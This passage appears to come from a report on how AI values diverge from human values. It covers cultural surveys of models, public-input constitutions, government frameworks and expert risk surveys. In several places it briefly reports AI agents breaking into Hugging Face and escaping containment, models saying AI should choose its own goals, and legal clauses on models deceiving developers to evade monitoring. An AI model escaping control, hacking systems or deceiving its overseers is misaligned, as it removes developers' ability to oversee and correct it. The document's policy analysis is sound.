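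That comparison used a well-known map of cultures with two axes. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the comparison with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused to answer too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the Chinese models, all fell on the self-expression side.

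Nguyen and Ahmad also tested whether a model's exact position means anything. They asked each question repeatedly, changing the random numbers that the program uses to generate text, and then in 30 different wordings. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread between repeats + spread between wordings) ÷ spread between models

If a model's answers to a ten-point question vary by 0.3 between repeats and by 0.9 between wordings, while different models' answers vary by 1, the ratio of variation within the model to variation between models is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the model differs from itself more than it differs from other models, which happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). A friendlier or more combative instruction could move a model by up to 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some real countries are from each other. A claim that some model "thinks like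 a Dane" therefore deserves little trust. The evidence for the models' general lean is stronger, because random noise would have scattered them across both halves of the map.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared people and models using everyday prompts instead of questionnaires. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to these prompts and asked which they preferred. For a prompt about coping with a loss, for example, one answer might appeal to faith and another might say that healing takes time. In every country many people preferred traditional answers and many preferred secular ones. But when 21 models wrote their own answers in English, the answers almost entirely reflected secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell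 within the range that the models covered. In Hindi some of the models gave more traditional and security-minded answers.

Models' advice on personal problems leans the same way. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. He scored the advice from 1 (put the family or group first) to 5 (put the individual first) and compared it with answers to a related survey question from the same country. For example, if Indian opinion on women's careers is 2.08 and the advice scores 3.9, the gap is 1.82. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and the gap was largest in Nigeria, at 1.85. Japan was the exception, because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people say they are. All three models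 were more deferential about challenging a manager than the surveys would suggest.

Two other AI models scored this advice, and they agreed only moderately. The gap was also 0.68 in Germany, so the models giving advice are not simply repeating Western opinion. They seem to favour individual choice more than many Western people do. It is also unclear whether national opinion is the right standard for advice, since a Nigerian woman who asks a chatbot whether to give up her career may be asking because she disagrees with her neighbours.

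*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain where the lean comes from. The study put 101 survey questions to four models, and GPT-5.4's answers were on average 0.34 away from national opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model which country its user came from hardly changed that distance, but asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced it to 0.27. Two of the other three models also did best when predicting, by a clear margin. So the models often have more information about a country's opinions than their own answers reflect, and the lean comes partly from default behaviour, not just from a lack of information.

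The distance of 0.34 partly reflects the fact that each model gave a single answer to each question. If a country splits 70/30, even the best single answer is 0.3 away from it, and a citizen picked at random would be 0.42 away on average. By that standard, the models are not strikingly far from anyone. They are unusual in that they all miss in similar directions, whereas a country's citizens differ from its average in every direction.

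These studies used different models, questions and scales, so comparing their results by date doesn't show whether the lean has grown or shrunk since 2023.

### What models say and what they do

A survey answer shows what a model picks from a list, but the model may act differently when carrying out a task. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to models. It compares the principles a model gives in reply to a general question with its choices in detailed situations.

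Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used 4,941 scenarios to test whether what models say in a situation matches the values they state. The models stated the values that mattered, reasoned about the situation and wrote what they would say in it. The dialogue consistently failed to match their stated values, even after explicit reasoning. Having a second system check and rewrite the finished dialogue helped more than correcting the reasoning beforehand.

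People, like models, don't always act on the values they state. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in realistic scenarios, and found only a modest match for both. A developer therefore can't use a questionnaire to certify how a model will behave, least of all an agent under pressure to complete a task.

In *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked 72 people and five models which values AI should uphold. The models tended to agree that AI should choose its own goals, while most of the people disagreed. Shen and colleagues consider this a worrying sign that models might escape human control. But stated values and behaviour are only loosely connected, so the models' answers are weak evidence that any of them would have acted on the idea.

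*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is an Anthropic study of the values Claude expresses in use. It started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in Claude's answers. For instance, if a user complained that her job didn't suit her and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

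The labelling produced 3,307 different values. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in 23% of the conversations, and transparency in 17%. Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500. Many values depended on the subject. Claude brought up healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. It often repeated a value the user had expressed, such as authenticity. It strongly resisted users in 3% of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

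This is better evidence than a questionnaire because people were using the model for their own purposes, not testing its values. It suggests that Claude mostly behaved as Anthropic intended, which concerns the second of the four comparisons, between a model and its developer's principles. It is much weaker evidence about the third, between those principles and the values of the people affected. A model that does what it is asked will show helpfulness almost by definition, whatever the request. Huang and colleagues also work for Anthropic and used one Claude model to judge others. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked, but a reasonable label can still miss something a critic of the company would have noticed.

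### Letting the public write the principles

If surveys can't reveal one correct set of values, who chooses them matters more. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, like Gabriel, want the choice to be fair. They regard the disagreements over truth and restrictions as political, and want a wider range of people to take part in decisions that companies now make privately. A fair procedure wouldn't break the circle of majorities, since somebody still has to choose the voting rule. But people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they could speak, knew the rule in advance and can reopen the question later.

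The best-known experiment is *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues published in 2024. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers trained one model on the principles that won broad support and another on principles written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively, while the other model was more likely to refuse.

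So public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. But only Americans took part, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards public participation in this kind of training. In its own principles at the time, Anthropic dealt with the rest of the world partly by telling the model to prefer answers that a non-Western audience would be least likely to find offensive, so the model had to guess what those people would object to.

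Consulting more countries would help, though people can agree on a word and still want different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe discussions in Nigeria, Germany and Japan in which participants agreed that AI in education should be accessible. The Nigerians took "accessible" to mean good-quality answers, while the Germans and Japanese took it to mean answers suited to each student.

### One model or many

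Different communities could instead use different models, or they could share one model that adapts to each user. In the example of the worried patient, group 1 would get a candid chatbot, group 2 a kind one and group 3 a cautious one. The circle of majorities would no longer matter, because nobody would have to accept another group's ranking.

To build such models, developers first have to learn what each community prefers, and the usual method makes this difficult because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to an everyday prompt in the normal way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, so a religious rater would usually have no religious answer to pick. Even PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models, were too alike for standard training methods to learn these preferences. But when Zhang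 and colleagues simply asked the model for four answers that represented diverse values, the 15% figure rose to 60%, so the problem looks fairly easy to fix.

Fitting a model to one person has achieved less so far. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried to predict which answers PRISM participants would prefer. Information about the individual improved their predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone prefers improved them by 1.11. They also report that *PRISM-X*, which went back to 530 of the participants two years later, found only marginal gains from training on a person's own choices. People differed in stable ways, especially in how long they liked answers to be. But half of them had held six conversations or fewer, which is too little to learn much from, so more data might change the result.

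A person's nationality is a poor guide to their values. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues studied, a substantial share of people fell into each quarter of the cultural map, so an "Indian model" built around average Indian values would suit many Indians badly.

Separate models also work only when each person's choice affects mainly that person. Two patients who want different amounts of candour can each have a chatbot that suits them, but if a father wants his daughter's chatbot to recommend obedience and she doesn't, separate models can't satisfy both. Some researchers therefore propose letting people adjust a model within limits that the wider community sets. The community then has to agree on the limits, and restrictions were among the subjects that most divided PRISM participants.

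## How governments and international bodies have framed the gap

Governments have written down many limits on AI since 2019. Their texts can be compared on four questions: which gap between AI and human values they describe, whose values count, what evidence obliges anyone to act, and who has to act. Most official texts cover the first two at length and neglect the others. Few carry penalties for people or companies that ignore them.

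### Rights and human dignity

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. The current version, from 2024, asks everyone who builds or operates an AI system to respect "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values". It also asks them to make sure people can override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. More than 45 governments support the principles, but there is no penalty for ignoring them.

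In November 2021, 193 countries adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It covers the environment and cultural diversity as well as human rights. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" and that, as a rule, people should not leave life and death decisions to them. China adopted it, but the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. Member countries report on their progress, but UNESCO cannot force them to follow the recommendation.

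Both texts are mainly about the people an AI system affects, whether or not they use it. Welfare software that wrongly stops payments to single mothers breaches these principles even if it does exactly what the welfare office asked.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts this concern into law. Its stated purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It relies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which governments agreed on in 2000 and courts already apply, to settle whose values count. Judges also have long practice in weighing rights that conflict, such as privacy and free expression. This is a workable answer to value pluralism for people in Europe, but it does nothing for people elsewhere, such as a woman in Lagos who uses a chatbot made in California.

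Duties under the EU's AI Act usually depend on how people use a system. Since February 2025 the Act has banned a few practices, including social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and policing, were due to begin in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), amendments postponed most of these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

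The same amendments added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. Since August, chatbots have also had to identify themselves as machines. The companion chatbot from the earlier example would have to tell a lonely man in Europe that it is a program, but it could still tell him that it loves him, unless that was harmful manipulation.

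The postponed rules are the ones that most protect people who had no say in whether a system was used. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, that the European Commission is still collecting comments on a form for assessing how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. From December 2027, certain organisations will have to complete the form before using such a system. Until then, a town that uses software to rank benefit applicants has no duty under this part of the Act to find out whom the ranking might harm.

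### Losing control

In November 2023, 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, met for a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Their joint declaration, which the EU also supported, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of potentially catastrophic harm. This is the first of the four comparisons, between a model and what people want it to do. The declaration does not specify whose intent counts, which may be why so many governments could agree to it. It gives developers of the most powerful systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but sets no threshold or penalty.

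The summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, which came out in February. It describes the evidence without recommending particular policies. The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later. The break-in is relevant to the judgement that these abilities were improving, but it doesn't contradict the report, since OpenAI was able to contain the agents.

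The experts also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. Few other official texts address the question of evidence as seriously, although the experts leave governments to decide how much evidence is enough.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to naming the gap. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists "misalignment with human intent or values" as a possible source. Companies that sign must assess this risk and three others: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

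A model can satisfy concerns about control but not concerns about rights, or the reverse. A model that helped a government track down its critics would be under perfect human control but would violate most of UNESCO's Recommendation. If a model refused to be switched off because it was protecting those critics, it would be defending their rights but escaping human control.

### A European duty in practice

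Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The Commission can add models below the threshold, and developers can argue for an exception. The operation count is easy to calculate and is a rough guide to capability, but it doesn't measure how well the model behaves.

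Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer is the first to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Companies that sign the code set their own risk tiers and state which they will accept. They then test the model, normally with help from outside evaluators, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists the powers the Commission has had since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

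The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets the duty behind the code. Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's company accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

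So far the Commission has used its powers mainly to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material.

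*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, calls the July break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic the first test of the Act's limits. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened and which of them affected Europe. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies do report incidents. But the Commission had learned of some from the press, and companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This weakens any rule that relies on developers' reports, because a developer has to notice an incident before reporting it. OpenAI, for example, took days to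 work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The Act may not cover the July break-in. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, its research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The wording gives them a good argument, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and an internal research model was mainly responsible for the break-in. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission could reply that this became a real-world test when the agents reached another company's computers. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data on a system's intended use, which hardly describes an escape. The Commission would have a stronger case against a model that was already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the duty to manage the risk of losing control of a model begins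 only after the stage at which the best-known failure occurred.

Fines are some way off. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the procedural rules were still a draft. Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. In November, Stuart Russell and others signed an open letter urging EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. As Uuk summarises it, the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they say the EU needs the means to check.

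### Neutrality, dominance and self-policing in the United States

An order President Trump signed in January 2025 commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", partly to promote human flourishing. American policy under Trump focuses on the gap between the country and its rivals, and treats a shrinking lead as the danger.

A second order, in July 2025, concerned the values of AI models. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI* directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of such a dogma. It does not restrict products for other buyers, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke"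 AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage in which the government describes itself as "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

The order also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements. But models can lean towards secular and individualist answers without anyone intending it, so a developer could truthfully deny any intent and still sell the government such a model. Neutrality is also hard to define because people who ask for truth mean different things by it. Brookings asks what freedom from ideological dogma would mean in practice.

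The duty takes effect through government contracts. According to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order gave the budget office 120 days to issue guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures. The budget office issued the guidance in December 2025. The agency buying a model assesses it largely from documents the developer supplies, with no numerical threshold. New contracts must include terms that can make the developer pay for removing a model that breaks the principles, according to PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules. Agencies can therefore enforce the principles without a court or regulator, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they have.

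On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses. Each company promises to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models" and to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and a committee of the company's board oversees both. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Meta had previously refused to sign the EU's code. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign the accord.

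Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls would pass if they worked as intended. The accord therefore measures a model against what its developer wants, and does not consider the values of the people affected or the direction of the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

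Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met companies that had signed an AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the later date. The public will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but whether the auditor finds anything, and whether the public hears of it, depends on the companies.

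The binding American rules on loss of control come from the states. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. These include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, so the state would probably have to rely on the deception clause to treat it as reportable. A violation can cost up to $1 million, far less than the EU's maximum.

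### Social values and human control in China

China has the most specific official test of whether a chatbot's output reflects required values. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. The Communist Party lists twelve of these values, including democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. Several of these words also appear in the OECD's principles, but supporters of the two texts understand them very differently.

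A Chinese standards committee published detailed requirements in February 2024, and most of them later became a national standard. A developer must compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first group of which concerns core socialist values. The developer then draws 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set on subjects such as China's political system and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics.

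The developer usually runs these tests, but a service that could influence public opinion also has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The internet regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The regulator can order changes or suspend a service, and other laws provide for fines. The third comparison, between a model's principles and the values of the people affected, hardly arises in China because the state defines those values for everyone. The precise thresholds measure conformity with the official position, so they cannot show whether Chinese users agree with it.

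Beijing also regulates companion chatbots. Draft rules from December 2025 would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable some humanlike agents because of the rules.

Abroad, China mostly describes the gap as a question of security and control. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a "people-centered approach" and respect for each country's sovereignty, which would let each government decide which values its chatbots should express. President Xi told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese government account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

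### Talks between rivals

An American official could also use Xi's phrase, and the two governments have begun to talk on that basis. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one has "SI", for super intelligence, wherever the Chinese one has "AI".

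The channel could matter a great deal if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing had an hour to decide whether this was an attack. But neither statement defines "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the term covers a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

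Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions of the agreement from Bessent. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow a machine to order a small strike by itself. President Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment in November 2024, affirming in writing that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

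A wider agreement looks distant. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The EU still wants a global pact, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make one easier. Hungary's technology minister asked the EU to initiate an agreement on 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, and ministers from France and Estonia also called for more cooperation.

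### Do broad words commit anyone?

There is a good deal of evidence that governments endorse human values because doing so doesn't oblige them to act. Countries that practise mass surveillance adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, which opposes it. The United States has supported the OECD principles since 2019, but Congress has not turned them into a general law on AI.

Britain, the host at Bletchley, has not legislated for the most powerful models either. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on them. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator to address what it considers severe risks to human rights. The committee can recommend a law, but only the government can be fairly sure of getting one through Parliament. The committee's call also suggests that a government can take the lead on the risk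 of losing control of AI while leaving people with few specific protections against the systems already in use.

Defenders of declarations reply that vague texts supply the language for later laws. Some of these borrowings are easy to trace. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows one that the OECD adopted in 2023. Its introductory explanation of systemic risk repeats the Bletchley Declaration's words about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and negotiators settled that part of the law a month after the summit. The code of practice then included loss of control. By November 2026 the Commission was using the Act to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped.

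Shared wording does not prove influence, though. The Act and UNESCO's Recommendation both reject social scoring, but the Commission had proposed its ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members voted. Europe would probably have regulated general-purpose models without the Bletchley Declaration, because ChatGPT had already drawn legislators' attention to them. The declaration probably made a smaller contribution by giving negotiators a description of the risk that the United States and China had already accepted, which made it harder to dismiss as a peculiarly European concern.

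Wording from Bletchley went into a binding law in the EU but led to none in Britain. The wording alone cannot explain the difference, since the EU already had a law under negotiation and an institution ready to enforce it. The White House accord may provide another test, because its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, a company could face a penalty for failing to hire an auditor, but it would still need to decide what the auditor should measure and against whose values.

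The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Which distance | Whose values | What triggers action | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles and UNESCO Recommendation | AI from human rights | Everyone affected | No set threshold | Governments and developers | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, rules on uses | AI from fundamental rights | People in the EU, through its Charter | A banned or high-risk use | Developers and organisations using AI | Binding; most high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
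| EU AI Act, rules on powerful models, with the code of practice | Models from human intent or values | The EU's, though developers set their own risk tiers | 10²⁵ training operations; a serious incident | Developers, then the AI Office | Binding duty, voluntary code; Commission is requesting information |
| Bletchley Declaration and International AI Safety Report | Models from human intent | Left open | No set threshold | Developers and governments | Not binding |
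| US order of July 2025 | Models from truth and neutrality | The federal government's, as a buyer | Breach of contract | Agencies and their suppliers | Binds agencies; suppliers through contracts |
| White House accord | Models from what developers intend | The companies' | A fault that a company or its auditor finds | Six companies | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| California law | Models from their developers' control | The state's | Death, injury or dangerous deception | Largest developers | Binding since January 2026 |
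| China's generative AI rules | Answers from "core socialist values" | The state's | Failed tests or forbidden content | Providers, then the regulator | Binding; registration in use |
| US-China talks | AI from human control | Both governments' | An undefined "incident" | Both governments | Political agreement only |

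## What surveys of experts have found

The International AI Safety Report told governments that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other, so quoting only one can give a misleading picture of how worried the field is. In one, half the researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10% or more. In the other, only 3% called that kind of disaster their greatest worry, and nearly nine in ten thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

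### A median of 10%

The higher figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, discarded those from people it had invited by mistake, and analysed the remaining 1,580.

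In the best-known question, researchers estimate how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median, or middle, answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median.

Different respondents saw one of three slightly different versions of the question. Across all three, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers to the general question in the 2023 edition ranged from 0% to 70%, even after excluding the highest and lowest 5% of answers.

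Some of this variation may come from how respondents interpret the word "disempowerment". David Dalrymple, who thinks extinction is unlikely but a gradual loss of human power is inevitable, could give a very low number or a very high one, depending on whether he counted that loss as severe. The 10% figure therefore includes outcomes other than extinction, although people often quote it as the chance that everyone dies.

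The median was 5% in 2023, so it doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but by much less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median can move from 5% to 10% when the share of researchers who say 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question.

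The wording of a question can affect the answers far more than the year in which it is asked. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2042, 19 years earlier than the answer researchers gave in 2016. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers to the extinction question varied less with wording. In 2023, the median was 5% or 10% for all three versions, though these versions were also more similar to one another.

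### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked researchers about their worries rather than their forecasts in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which people answered in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories and put some answers in two or three.

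| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

Most of these researchers worried about what people will do with AI rather than what it will do by itself. One dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence but feared people using much stupider systems for their own benefit. Jobs, concentrated power and inequality, which concern the industry's course more than any model's behaviour, made up about 15% of the answers, while alignment and existential risk made up about 7%.

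In the same survey, 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The 87% includes those who thought the two were about equal, so it could include researchers who expected both to be very large.

These results are compatible with a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, because a question about people's greatest worry records only the first item on each person's list. If every researcher put extinction second, 0% would be recorded as most worried about it. A homeowner who worries most about damp may still pay for fire insurance, even if she thinks her house has only a 1% chance of burning down one day. Similarly, someone who expects misinformation to get worse almost every year, and gives extinction a 10% chance at some unknown date, may well name misinformation as their greatest worry.

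AI Impacts found both patterns in the same survey. Portfolio reports that 83% of its respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. About 70% felt the same about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. A smaller share, 46%, had this level of concern about powerful AI with badly set goals, the item that comes closest to the first of the four comparisons, between a model and what people want it to do.

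Experts are also both hopeful and worried about AI more often than public debate suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, many respondents who expected AI to turn out well overall still saw a real chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

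O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", the view that Narayanan and Kapoor defend. The answers support this as a description of what researchers spend their time worrying about, but the survey included no question about how likely they think a catastrophe is. A government would therefore learn more from the London survey when deciding which problems to work on this year, and more from AI Impacts when deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely disaster.

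### The dispute over method

The London team thinks the AI Impacts questions are badly framed because asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. It also points out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which the team wrote about its own survey, says the answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not as predictions.

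Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can avoid guessing about the future. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is already acting on some guess, so it may as well hear what informed people expect. She adds that people used to assume nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and that the surveys disproved this. But she calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. The two teams agree that the numbers are not dependable predictions, but disagree about whether collecting them is useful.

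Grace also criticises the London survey for its low response rate. She puts it at 4%, compared with 15% for her own 2023 survey. The London paper reports 7.6%. Both figures for the London survey are correct, because they are calculated from different groups of people.

| Stage of the London survey | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
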